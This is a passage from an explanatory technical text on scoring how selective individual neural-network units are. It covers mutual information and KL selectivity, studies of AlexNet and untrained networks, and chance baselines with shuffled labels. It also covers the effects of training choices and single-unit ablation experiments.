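The scores so far all describe how well a unit picks out one class. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class label in general, in bits. If T is the activation and Y the label, it is

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible values, where p is the probability of each value. H(T | Y) is how uncertain we still are about the activation, on average, once we know the digit.

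Unit B gives its high value on 10% of the images, so H(T) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits. Knowing the digit removes all of this uncertainty, so B's mutual information is also 0.469 bits. Unit C is active on 20% of the images and the digit again determines its activation, so its mutual information is 0.722 bits. Unit A is active on only 1%, so H(T) is 0.081 bits. Knowing the digit leaves 0.047 bits of that uncertainty, because a seven may or may not activate A, so A's mutual information is 0.034 bits. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits, so none of the three units comes close to identifying the digit alone.

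C carries more information than B because it divides the digits more evenly. A unit that can only be on or off carries the most information, one bit, when it is on for five digits and off for the other five. Such a unit would have a selectivity index of 0.38 and a top-K purity not much above 0.2, so the units most useful for telling digits apart need not prefer any single digit. A unit can also carry information about a class by being silent for it. One that outputs 0 on every seven and 2.0 on everything else has a mutual information of 0.469 bits, the same as B.

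Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, propose a related score that does look for a single class. KL selectivity compares the distribution of a unit's activations on one class with the distribution over all images, and takes the class for which they differ most:

KL selectivity = the largest value, over all classes y, of Σ P(t | y) log₂ (P(t | y) / P(t))

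The sum runs over the possible activation values t and is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For B and the class 7, only the value 3.0 contributes. It has a probability of 1 on sevens and 0.1 overall, which gives log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. C gets log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits and A gets 0.21. Mutual information is the average of these divergences over all classes, weighted by class size, so it cannot exceed KL selectivity.

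Both scores need activations to take a limited number of values, but real activations are continuous. Amjad and colleagues therefore sort them into bins, and the choice of bins can determine the result. With two bins divided at zero, unit B is always "active" and has a mutual information of 0. If the bins are so narrow that each image has its own, any unit appears to identify the label perfectly, because each bin contains only one image's label. Using few bins and many images avoids the second problem but not the first.

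Amjad and colleagues also describe cases where these scores would be a poor guide to importance. One digit may be so easy to recognise that it determines the KL selectivity of every unit in a layer, in which case the ranking gives no information about the other nine digits. Two units with identical outputs both score highly, although the network needs only one of them. And if the class in a two-class problem depends on whether two units agree, each unit may carry zero bits on its own even though the two together determine the class exactly.

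### How the rankings disagree

| Score | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 purity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Top-100 purity | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.034 | 0.469 | 0.722 |
| KL selectivity (bits) | 0.21 | 3.32 | 2.32 |

B ranks first or ties for first on every row except mutual information, but has the lowest selectivity index. A has the highest possible index and ties for first on top-10 purity, but comes last on four of the six rows. C has the highest mutual information and the lowest recall at perfect precision. These units are invented and unusually tidy, so the measures may not disagree as much on real ones.

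### Gale and colleagues' comparison

Gale and colleagues tried several of these scores on the same trained units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded 5,210 hidden units: 233 in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in the first fully connected layer and 2,239 in the last hidden layer. Their "precision" is top-K purity with the ImageNet classes as labels, using K = 60 in the main results and K = 100 in the appendix.

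None of the units separated a class completely. In the last hidden layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, but the highest recall at perfect precision was only 0.08. The unit with that recall responded most to monarch butterflies and had an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97, but at least one image from another class activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

One AlexNet unit in the first fully connected layer had an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Of its top 60 images, 59 were monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But the data set has 1,241 monarch images, so recall was only about 5%. The remaining monarchs were spread over the unit's whole range of activation, down to zero. Unit A also has high purity and low recall, but for a different reason. A is silent on 90% of the sevens, whereas this unit is silent on only 5.8% of the monarchs. Most monarchs activate it,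 but too weakly to be separated from the other classes.

A lower threshold catches more monarchs and also lets in a flood of other images. The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, was again a monarch unit. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not monarchs, and they call this its false-alarm rate. By the usual definition, which they also give in their methods, the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that exceed the threshold, and an informedness of 0.91 means that it is at most about 9%. But 9% of 720,000 images is roughly 65,000, more than fifty times the number of monarchs. (With these class sizes, the share of non-monarchs above the threshold works out at about 98%, slightly below the reported figure. The argument does not depend on the difference.)

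Across the units, the scores were only loosely related. Precision correlated at 0.38 with the selectivity index and at 0.15 with maximum informedness, while the index and informedness correlated at 0.14. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 on its top 100 images.

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what a unit responds to. They generated synthetic images that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of the output units tested, but for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the first fully connected layer. Even for those few hidden units, the object people named seldom matched the class with the highest mean activation.

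AlexNet dates from 2012, so Gale and colleagues also tested supposed bus detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had labelled these units using Network Dissection, which compares the part of an image where a unit is active with the pixels that people have marked as a given object. A unit counts as a detector if the intersection over union is above 0.04. The group tested 49 such units on 100,000 images, of which 300 were buses. Nearly every bus activated each unit to some degree, but so did between 22% and 97% of the other images, depending on the unit. The best precision among the 49 was 0.58, and one unit with a fairly high Network Dissection score had no buses among its top 100 images. The bus units therefore miss few buses but respond to many other images, which is the opposite fault to that of the butterfly unit with a precision of 0.98.

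### The dispute over "object detectors"

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. In their view, a unit such as the 0.98 butterfly unit responds to some unknown visual feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. They accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of convention. The strictest standard would reserve the term for localist units. A weaker one would require a threshold at which the unit has more hits than either misses or false alarms. They allow that someone might defend an even lower standard, but they consider 8% recall at perfect precision too low to call a unit a detector.

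Under the weaker standard, unit B is a detector of sevens. Unit A fails because it has 10 hits and 90 misses, and unit C narrowly fails for 4s because its hits only equal its false alarms, at 100 each. The standard is stricter when there are more classes. With ten equally common digits, a unit that responds to every image of its class can also respond to just under 11% of the other images and still pass. For monarchs in the AlexNet data, the limit is about 0.17%. A single hidden unit may not need to meet the standard, since the layers above combine the outputs of thousands of units.

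Someone who wanted to keep the term could also object to the choice of labels. Zhou and colleagues had raters name whatever the pictures had in common, while Gale and colleagues counted only ImageNet classes, which puts units that respond to broader categories at a disadvantage. All the volunteers who saw the synthetic images for one AlexNet unit recognised objects in them, and their label for it was "dogs". ImageNet has classes for many breeds but none for dogs in general, so a unit that responded to every dog and nothing else would have low precision for any one class.

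Recall may also be low because several units each detect a different variety of the same class. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, Zhou and colleagues found six units for lamps, each responding to a different type of lamp, and nine for people at different scales or doing different things. If each of the six units responds to only one type of lamp, none will have high recall for lamps as a whole. However, such a unit detects a type of lamp rather than lamps in general. Likewise, if a unit detects only sevens with a crossbar, calling it a seven unit overstates what it does.

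Besides looking at top images, Zhou and colleagues tested the units on 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined every object, and measured how well the active regions matched the outlines. This measure does count missed objects, and they describe the performance of many units as very high. The number of units for each kind of object had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for identifying a scene, against 0.54 with how common the object was. This suggests that the objects people recognised in the units are related to the task the network learned. But 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues do not rule out that the network also uses other kinds of representation.

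The two groups' results are therefore largely compatible. A unit's top images can show a clear theme, and the unit can respond to that theme throughout a data set, even if its activation isn't enough to identify a labelled class. The evidence against the stronger reading of "detector" seems solid, at least for the networks and units that Gale and colleagues tested. Bowers and colleagues had earlier found localist units in small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) when the task was to remember several words at once, but not when the words came one at a time. Gale and colleagues suggest that holding several items in memory may require such units, but they acknowledge that the small size of those networks could also be the reason. If the first explanation is right, a digit classifier has little need for localist units because it handles one image at a time.

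More recent work on language models has found the same gap between precision and recall, although less often. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a language model's activations as a large set of rarely active features. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Tian and colleagues gave 15 such texts to another language model, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction of the new texts that activated the feature. They call this fraction the feature's sensitivity, which corresponds to recall.

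Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Poor writing by the model does not seem to explain these failures. In a blind test, human judges rated 79% of the model-written texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The true proportion of low-sensitivity features could well be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the features they sampled, either for being rare or for not responding reliably to shortened versions of their own top texts. Average sensitivity fell as the autoencoders grew wider.

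## Chance levels, untrained networks and training choices

Most selectivity scores measure how far a unit's best class stands apart from the others. One of the ten digits always ranks first, even if the unit's activations have nothing to do with digits, so noise alone produces scores above zero. This chance level depends on which score is used, the number of images and how often the unit is active.

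### How high noise can score

Suppose a unit's ranking of the 10,000 MNIST test images is unrelated to the digit. Its top 10 images are then ten random draws, and the probability that a particular digit, say 7, fills five or more of the ten places is 0.0016. The probability that any of the ten digits does so is about 0.016, so a layer of 512 such units would contain about 8 with a top-10 purity of at least 0.5. A paper that shows only the best units of a layer would show those 8. Raising the purity cut-off to 0.7 reduces the expected number to 0.05.

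Pure noise gives an average top-10 purity of 0.27 and an average top-100 purity of about 0.15, even though each digit makes up only a tenth of the images.

The selectivity index has the same bias. Take a unit whose activation has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on every digit. With n images per digit, each class-conditional mean has a standard error of 1/√n, and the highest of ten such means lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. With 100 images per digit, the highest mean is therefore about 1.154 and the other nine average 0.983, which gives an index of 0.171 / 2.137 = 0.08. With 1,000 images per digit the expected index is 0.03. As long as the result is small, a rough formula for ten digits is

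expected index from noise ≈ 0.86 × (standard deviation / mean) / √n

The ratio of standard deviation to mean is large for sparse units, so their scores are much more inflated. For example, a unit might output 5.0 on ten of 1,000 images, chosen without regard to the digit, and 0 on the rest. The most common digit usually accounts for two or three of the ten active images, which gives an index of 0.38 or 0.59. The average index for such units is 0.52, and it is still about 0.23 when they are active on 100 of 10,000 images. One layer can therefore have a higher average index than another just because its units are active less often.

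### Held-out images and shuffled labels

The bias arises because the same images determine both the preferred class and the score. The following procedure separates the two steps and then checks the result against chance:

1. Count the units that are silent on every image, report their number and leave them out of the averages.
2. Divide the test images at random into two halves, with the same share of each digit in both.
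3. Find each unit's preferred digit on the first half.
4. Score the unit for that digit on the second half, and keep any negative scores.
5. Shuffle the labels among the images, leave the activations as they are, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The results show what the unit scores by chance.
6. Calculate a p-value for the unit: (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels) / (1 + number of shuffles).
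7. Correct for the number of units tested.

Steps 3 and 4 remove the bias from the average. A noise unit's index now averages 0 and its top-10 purity averages 0.10. In a layer of 512 noise units, fewer than one on average should reach a purity of 0.5 for the digit chosen in advance. Some noise units will score below zero, and setting those scores to zero would bring back part of the bias. Splitting the images into two halves makes each score less precise, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the precision.

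Like resampling, the split identifies the unit that responds to a single image, because that unit does not activate on one of the halves. The split does not flag unit A, whose preference for sevens is real despite its low recall.

A random split of MNIST puts the same people's handwriting in both halves, because nearly half the test images come from only 48 writers. A unit that responds to one person's way of writing a 7 will look selective in both halves. Putting all of each writer's images in the same half would guard against this.

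The correction in step 7 matters because about 26 of 512 noise units would pass a threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of units, which gives about 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (1 + number of shuffles), so reaching that threshold requires more than 10,000 shuffles. A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass.

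A common shortcut is to record the highest score in the layer on each shuffle and require each unit's real score to beat 95% of those maxima. This works badly for the selectivity index. A unit with two active images, one in each half, scores 1.0 whenever the shuffle gives both images the same digit, which happens about one time in ten. One such unit raises the threshold for the layer to 1.0. Computing a separate p-value for each unit avoids this problem.

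### Selectivity before training

Units A, B and C would all pass the shuffle test easily. Passing shows that a unit's activation is related to the digit, but it doesn't show that training created the relation. A 1 covers different pixels from a 0, and fewer of them, so even a randomly weighted sum of the pixels will usually differ between the two. With 1,000 images per digit, the test can detect small differences, so many units with random weights would probably pass. The same network before training is therefore a useful second baseline.

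The best-known evidence on untrained networks comes from *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). Baek, Song and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and recorded its last convolutional layer. They counted each position in each feature map as a separate unit, giving 43,264 units instead of 256. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any of five other categories (hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces), with 200 images in each category. They used a rank-sum test, which compares two sets of values by their ranks, with a threshold of p < 0.001 and no correction for the number of units. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units per network met this criterion.

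The missing correction doesn't explain that number, because only about 22 of 43,264 noise units would pass a single comparison in the right direction at this threshold, and a unit had to beat all five categories. When Baek and colleagues shuffled the responses of the selected units, the units' face-selectivity index dropped significantly. The selected units also responded more strongly to four sets of faces not used to select them than to images without faces. They responded much less to faces with scrambled parts, which suggests that they don't react only to local details such as an eye.

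The group repeated the search with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 39 of them also had selective units in the untrained network, so the effect was not limited to faces. Classes whose images formed tighter clusters in the layer's activations tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). Digits are simple shapes, so an untrained digit classifier may well contain many units that look digit-selective, although this experiment did not test one.

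Networks trained on ImageNet with faces added as an extra class had fewer face-selective units than untrained networks, but those units had a higher average selectivity index. The number of selective units and their average index can therefore move in opposite directions. After training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no class for them, the index was lower than before training.

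More recently, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) disputed that untrained networks are selective at all. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, they looked for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in about 35 trained networks and 20 untrained ones (four designs with five random starts each). A unit had to respond more to its category than to each of the others, with a t-value (the difference between two means divided by its standard error) above 7 in every comparison. The selected units then had to show the same preference on a separate set of images. Trained networks passed reliably. According to the results section, none of the untrained networks met the criterion "across faces, bodies, and scenes".

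The methods section mentions only that "several" untrained networks had no units above the threshold. This and the earlier wording can both be true if some networks had such units for one or two of the categories but none had them for all three. At a looser threshold of t > 3, Dipani and Ratan Murty found units in untrained networks, but the units' preference did not hold consistently on the new images.

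Much of the disagreement comes from the thresholds. With 288 images in most categories, a t-value of 7 requires the two means to differ by about 0.58 standard deviations, and a t-value of 3 by about 0.25. Baek and colleagues' criterion requires a difference of roughly 0.33. A unit with a weak but real preference for faces could therefore pass their test and fail one that requires a t-value of 7. A threshold of 3 admits even weaker units, and more units that pass by chance.

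The two studies also used different images. Both groups started from a public image set designed for finding category-selective regions in brain scans, but Baek and colleagues compared faces with narrow categories such as horns and chairs, while Dipani and Ratan Murty compared them with scenes, bodies, written characters, mixed objects and scrambled images. Dipani and Ratan Murty's second image set also included scenes, bodies and objects. The new sets used by Baek and colleagues contained only faces, so some of the difference in response between those faces and non-face images might reflect lighting or background. The way the random weights were drawn seems a less likely cause, because Baek and colleagues varied it widely with little effect.

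It seems most likely that untrained networks contain many weak preferences and that strong ones require training. Applying both criteria to the same untrained networks and images would settle much of the dispute.

The choice of score adds to the uncertainty. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) applied four common measures of face selectivity to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was a ratio index of the same form as the selectivity index, with a cut-off of 0.3. The others were d′ with a cut-off of 0.65, a rank-sum test at p < 0.001, and a t-test with a false-discovery correction. When each unit was a single position in a feature map, the ratio index flagged up to 20% of units as face-selective, and the other three flagged at most 3%. When each unit was a whole feature map, d′ flagged the most, up to 35%.

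The ratio index does not account for how much a unit's responses vary from image to image, which may explain why it flags so many single positions. Baek and colleagues also use the name "face-selectivity index", but they divide the difference between the means by a standard deviation, so values from the two papers are not comparable.

Lado and Dobs also checked how well the measures agreed on the ranking of units. Agreement increased with depth only in the trained network, and from the seventh convolutional layer onwards it was higher there than in an untrained network of the same design. A claim that an untrained network has selective units therefore depends more on the chosen score than the same claim about a trained one. The practical differences between measures may be smaller than the percentages suggest, though. When they used the activations of 96 feature maps selected by each measure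 to tell 100 people's faces apart, accuracy was very similar for all four measures.

### Optimizer, depth and width on MNIST

Training choices can substantially change the selectivity scores of digit units with little change in accuracy. Park, an undergraduate project, has the broadest set of MNIST measurements, with three training runs per setting. The networks had 256 sigmoid units in each hidden layer and trained for 30 epochs. Park compared four optimizers, which are rules for turning errors into weight changes. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one step size for every weight, while Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam adapt the step size to each weight. The table gives the average selectivity index over all hidden layers, with test accuracy in brackets.

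| Hidden layers | SGD | Adagrad | Adadelta | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 (97.7%) | 0.65 (98.1%) | 0.41 (98.2%) | 0.39 (98.1%) |
| 2 | 0.27 (97.8%) | 0.58 (98.1%) | 0.40 (98.3%) | 0.45 (98.1%) |
| 3 | 0.25 (97.4%) | 0.51 (97.8%) | 0.46 (98.1%) | 0.52 (98.1%) |
| 4 | 0.34 (94.3%) | 0.43 (68.1%) | 0.52 (97.9%) | 0.58 (98.0%) |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 0.54 (97.2%) | 0.61 (98.0%) |

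(The values are all positive, so the actual code presumably did not share the error in the printed pseudocode.)

With one hidden layer, the index is twice as high under Adagrad as under SGD, while accuracy differs by less than half a percentage point. Depth has no consistent effect, since each added layer raises the average index under Adam but lowers it under Adagrad. However, the deepest Adagrad network had largely failed to learn.

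The higher index under Adagrad could come from stronger digit preferences or from a difference in bias, which produced the same kind of gap for unit B. For example, a sigmoid unit that gives 0.9 on sevens and 0.5 on everything else has an index of 0.29. Lowering its bias by 2.2 changes the two values to 0.5 and 0.1 and raises the index to 0.67, although they are still 0.4 apart. Park's sparsity scores are consistent with a difference in bias, since Hoyer sparsity was 0.61 under Adagrad and 0.24 under SGD. They don't prove it, because stronger preferences could also have made the units sparser.

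Park varied several other settings:

- **Learning rate.** The index peaked at a step size slightly larger than the one that gave the best accuracy. With SGD at very large step sizes, sparsity was high while the index fell to 0.
- **Batch size.** Under SGD and Adam, updating the weights after every one or five images instead of every 50 raised the index considerably, with little change in accuracy.
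- **Batch content.** Filling each batch with a single digit raised the index under SGD and Adam but reduced accuracy.
- **Width.** Between 64 and 768 hidden units, the index generally rose with width. Under SGD with a batch size of one, it fell.
- **Weight decay.** Penalising large weights lowered both the index and sparsity under all four optimizers.

The length of training also affects the index. In the single-layer networks, the index rose during training under SGD, Adadelta and Adam, but under Adagrad it started high and fell while accuracy improved. A comparison after one epoch could therefore exaggerate a difference that shrinks later. Scores on the training and test images were almost the same by the end.

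Park takes the overall pattern as support for the view that high selectivity harms accuracy, but the table supports this only weakly. Under Adam, the index rises from 0.39 to 0.61 and accuracy drops by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the added layers could account for both changes.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* notes that selectivity is lower under dropout and batch normalisation, which is plausible. Dropout makes it harder for a network to depend on a single unit for any digit. Batch normalisation recentres and rescales each unit's weighted sums, so it can change how often the unit is active, and therefore its selectivity index, even if the unit still ranks the images in the same order.

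### Label noise

Wrong labels during training can make hidden units look more selective. Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, trained two MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 600 ReLU units. In one network, each label had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random digit at every training step. They called a unit "digit associated" if it was active at least twice as often for one digit as for any other. The network trained without label noise had 104 such units (17% of the layer), and the one trained with it had 222 (37%). The network trained with noise also had lower test error.

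The networks also differed in sparsity. A typical image activated about 50% of the units before training, 25% after training without label noise, and 6% after training with it. Sparsity matters because the criterion counts how often a unit is active and ignores how strongly, so a very sparse unit can meet it by chance. A unit that is active on ten images regardless of the digit has about a 14% chance of doing so. But chance can't explain most of the increase if the typical unit is active on 6% of the images, or about 60 test images of each digit, because it would almost never double the count for one digit.

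A shift in the units' thresholds is a more serious possibility. Suppose a unit's weighted sum, before the ReLU, has a mean of 1 on sevens and 0 on other digits, with a standard deviation of 1 for every digit. With no bias, the unit is active on 84% of sevens and 50% of other images, a ratio of 1.7, so it isn't digit associated. With a bias of −1.5, it is active on 31% of sevens and 7% of other images, a ratio of 4.6, so it easily qualifies as digit associated. The unit's weights and the distance between sevens and the other digits before the ReLU are the same in both cases.

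Cornacchia and colleagues give some reason to suspect such a shift. In experiments on artificial data with entirely random labels, they found that the hidden units' biases drifted steadily downwards until the units stopped responding to almost any input. Those conditions differ from MNIST with 10% noise, so the same may not hold there. Calculating the normalised margin on the weighted sums before the ReLU, where the bias only adds a constant, would show whether the units' preferences had also become stronger.

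The effect on sparsity, at least, also appeared in a larger network. The group trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with and without label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small share of the target instead of occasionally switching the label. In the layer before the output, a typical image activated 27.5% of the units with smoothing and 46.9% without. Test accuracy was slightly over 92% in both cases.

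### Grokking

In some tasks a network fits its training examples almost perfectly long before it does well on new ones. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Grokking complicates comparisons because two networks with the same training accuracy may be at different stages. Leon describes work by Merrill and colleagues in which a large, dense group of units dominates the network before the improvement, and a much smaller group takes over around the transition, leaving most of the other units irrelevant. A layer's average score could change a lot during this period while training accuracy stays the same.

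Leon added several biologically inspired mechanisms to small networks and tested which ones helped them generalise. The most effective was homeostasis, which regulates how active the hidden units are, followed by a mechanism that thins out the connections. Both act directly on activity or connectivity, so a change in sparsity in these networks may result from the mechanism itself and is not necessarily a sign that the network has generalised.

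One of the two tasks also shows how little a low class score can mean. In sparse parity, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of a few selected inputs are on. With three such inputs, let s be the number that are on. Three ReLU units can solve the task:

h₁ = max(0, s), h₂ = max(0, s − 1), h₃ = max(0, s − 2)

The sum h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ equals 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. If all eight input patterns are equally common, the three units have selectivity indices of 0, 0.2 and 1.0, yet the solution uses all three. The low average specialisation of 0.024 in one of Leon's parity networks is therefore not evidence that the network failed to learn the rule, and comparing it with an MNIST score would make little sense.

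Class structure in the hidden layer may not indicate generalisation either. Leon cites experiments by Han and colleagues on neural collapse, in which all examples of a class come to produce nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer. In these experiments, collapse could appear while a network was still memorising, and preventing collapse did not stop the network from generalising.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

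A comparison between two networks is sound when they differ in one training choice and share everything else that affects the score, including the test images, classes, activation function, layer width and definition of a unit. Park's four single-layer networks meet this standard fairly well, apart from the step size, which has to suit each optimizer. Comparing a trained network with its own starting weights is also sound, and it shows which preferences existed before training. Deeper networks need a separate score for each layer.

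Even in a well-matched comparison, a higher selectivity index can reflect sparser activity rather than a stronger digit preference. Reporting the chance level from shuffled labels accounts for the part of the index due to chance, and scoring the weighted sums before the activation function accounts for the part due to bias. If the index rises but the normalised margin of the weighted sums stays the same, the units have become less active without separating the digits any better.

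Because of these conditions, selectivity indices can rarely be compared between tasks. The last hidden layer of AlexNet has an average index of 0.85 and Park's single-layer Adam network has 0.39, but AlexNet has ReLU units and a thousand classes, both of which tend to raise the index. The choice of images matters too. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that two standard image sets for locating category-selective regions picked out very different units in the same artificial networks. Testing digit units on handwriting from another source would show whether they keep their preferences.

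Testing a claim about a training method requires several networks trained from different random starts. The 600 units of one network share a single training run, so they can't show how much the result varies between runs. Cornacchia and colleagues give one count for each condition. The gap between 104 and 222 is large enough that label noise probably has a real effect, but estimating the size of that effect would require repeated runs.

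## Removing one unit at a time

A selectivity score well above chance does not show that later layers use the unit. Single-unit ablation tests whether they do, and it takes little compute on MNIST. A network with 256 hidden units needs 257 passes through the test set, one with the network intact and one with each unit removed.

### The procedure

1. Run the test set through the intact network and record the loss, the overall accuracy and the accuracy on each digit.
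2. Fix one unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, for every image. In a convolutional layer, this means fixing the whole feature map.
3. Run the test set again with all other weights unchanged, and record the same quantities.
4. Subtract to find the rise in loss, the overall accuracy drop and the ten class accuracy drops, one for each digit.
5. Restore the unit and repeat with the next one.

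The loss is the quantity that training minimises. For a digit classifier, it is usually the average of −ln p over the images, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. Measuring the loss can reveal damage that doesn't change the accuracy. For example, if an ablation lowers p on an image from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss on that image rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the network still classifies it correctly.

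Meyes and colleagues removed the 20 units in the first hidden layer of their small MNIST network one at a time. Five of the results show how much the damage varies:

| Unit removed | Overall accuracy drop (points) | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points; 6 and 8 lose about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
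| 19 | 11.6 | mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect |

Removing any one of three other units did as little damage as removing unit 6. In a layer of only 20 units, the network therefore depended heavily on some and hardly at all on others.

Unit 19 comes closest to a "unit for the digit 1", but its removal can't have affected only that digit. About 11% of the test images are 1s, so misreading all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points. A drop concentrated on one digit also doesn't show that the unit responds mainly to that digit. For example, a unit might respond equally to 1s and 7s, while other units help the network recognise 7s. Removing that unit would then reduce accuracy only on 1s.

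Removing unit 3 improved accuracy on 5s, the largest gain for any digit after the removal of a single unit. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training may sacrifice a few digits to get many others right, and that removing a unit undoes part of this trade-off. A simpler possible explanation is that the network, which mislabels about 31% of the test images without unit 3, now answers "5" more often. That can raise accuracy on real 5s even if the network has become worse at telling 5s from other digits. Counting how often the network gives each answer would distinguish the two explanations.

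### The replacement value

Meyes and colleagues removed a unit by setting its incoming weights to zero. In their network this also fixes the unit's activation at zero, but in other networks it may not. A ReLU unit with a positive bias would still output that bias, and a sigmoid unit with no input outputs 0.5. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the zeroed sum, which can leave the unit with a constant positive output. Morcos and colleagues avoided these problems by fixing the activation itself.

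Zero is the usual replacement value, but it isn't always neutral. Unit B outputs 3.0 on every seven and 2.0 on every other image. Fixing it at zero removes its information about sevens, but also removes a constant input of 2.0 that the next layer adapted to during training. Fixing it at its mean of 2.1 removes the same information but leaves the average input unchanged, so zero should do more damage.

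Morcos and colleagues found the opposite when they removed increasing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing the feature maps with their average values did significantly more damage than replacing them with zero, so they used zero in their other experiments. They also warn that replacing a unit's activation with a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance drastically, which may explain the result.

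Unit C, for example, gives 0 on 800 images and 2.0 on 200, so it never takes its mean value of 0.4. Fixing it at zero changes its activation on only the 200 images, which averages to 0.4 across all 1,000. Fixing it at 0.4 changes its activation on every image, by 0.64 on average. If many units are like C, these small errors add up. Morcos and colleagues compared the two values only on CIFAR-10 and only for many maps at once, so their result may not hold for single units in a digit classifier.

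Replacing a unit's activation with zero also has no effect on images where the activation was already zero. This matters when researchers compare damage with selectivity. Unit A is active on only ten sevens, so removing it can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on sevens and 1 point overall, despite its selectivity index of 1.0. More generally, removing a ReLU unit with an index of 1.0 can affect only images of its preferred class, which limits the overall accuracy drop to 10 points when the ten digits are equally common. A unit that is active on every image has no such limit.

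### Morcos and colleagues' test

Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's selectivity index and the rise in test loss after fixing that unit at zero. They did this in three networks: their MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 units, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 2,816 feature maps, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report Spearman's rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss. This is 1 if both rank the units in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

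On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, and for many highly selective units the damage was very small. If this correlation comes from one network of 256 units, it is only about 1.5 standard errors above zero and could easily be due to chance.

On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Part of this negative correlation could come from combining layers. Selectivity increased with depth, while removing a unit did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Together, these trends would produce a negative correlation across the network even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation for each layer. Early layers accounted for nearly all of the negative relationship, and later layers showed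 none. Removing selective feature maps from the ImageNet network also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The selectivity index is highest for units with one preferred class, so it might have missed important units that respond to several. Morcos and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiments with mutual information, which can also be high for such units. The results were slightly less consistent, with some relationship between mutual information and importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but mutual information was generally a poor predictor of importance as well.

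Dead units may have made selectivity look like a better predictor than it is. A dead unit has a selectivity index of 0, and removing it does no damage, so each one adds a point where low selectivity goes with low damage. Leaving them out would probably lower both correlations.

Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods based on studying highly selective units may be misleading, and suggest that such units may even harm performance. Their ablation results support the first claim better than the second. Removing a harmful unit should lower the loss. The correlation of −0.428 shows only that removing more selective feature maps tends to raise the loss by less, which could be true even if every map helped. Morcos and colleagues also note that they tested selectivity for classes, not for visual features such as edges or textures.

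### Zhou and colleagues' reply

A unit could be vital for one class and still have little effect on the average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. They then removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, and measured accuracy on images not used for training.

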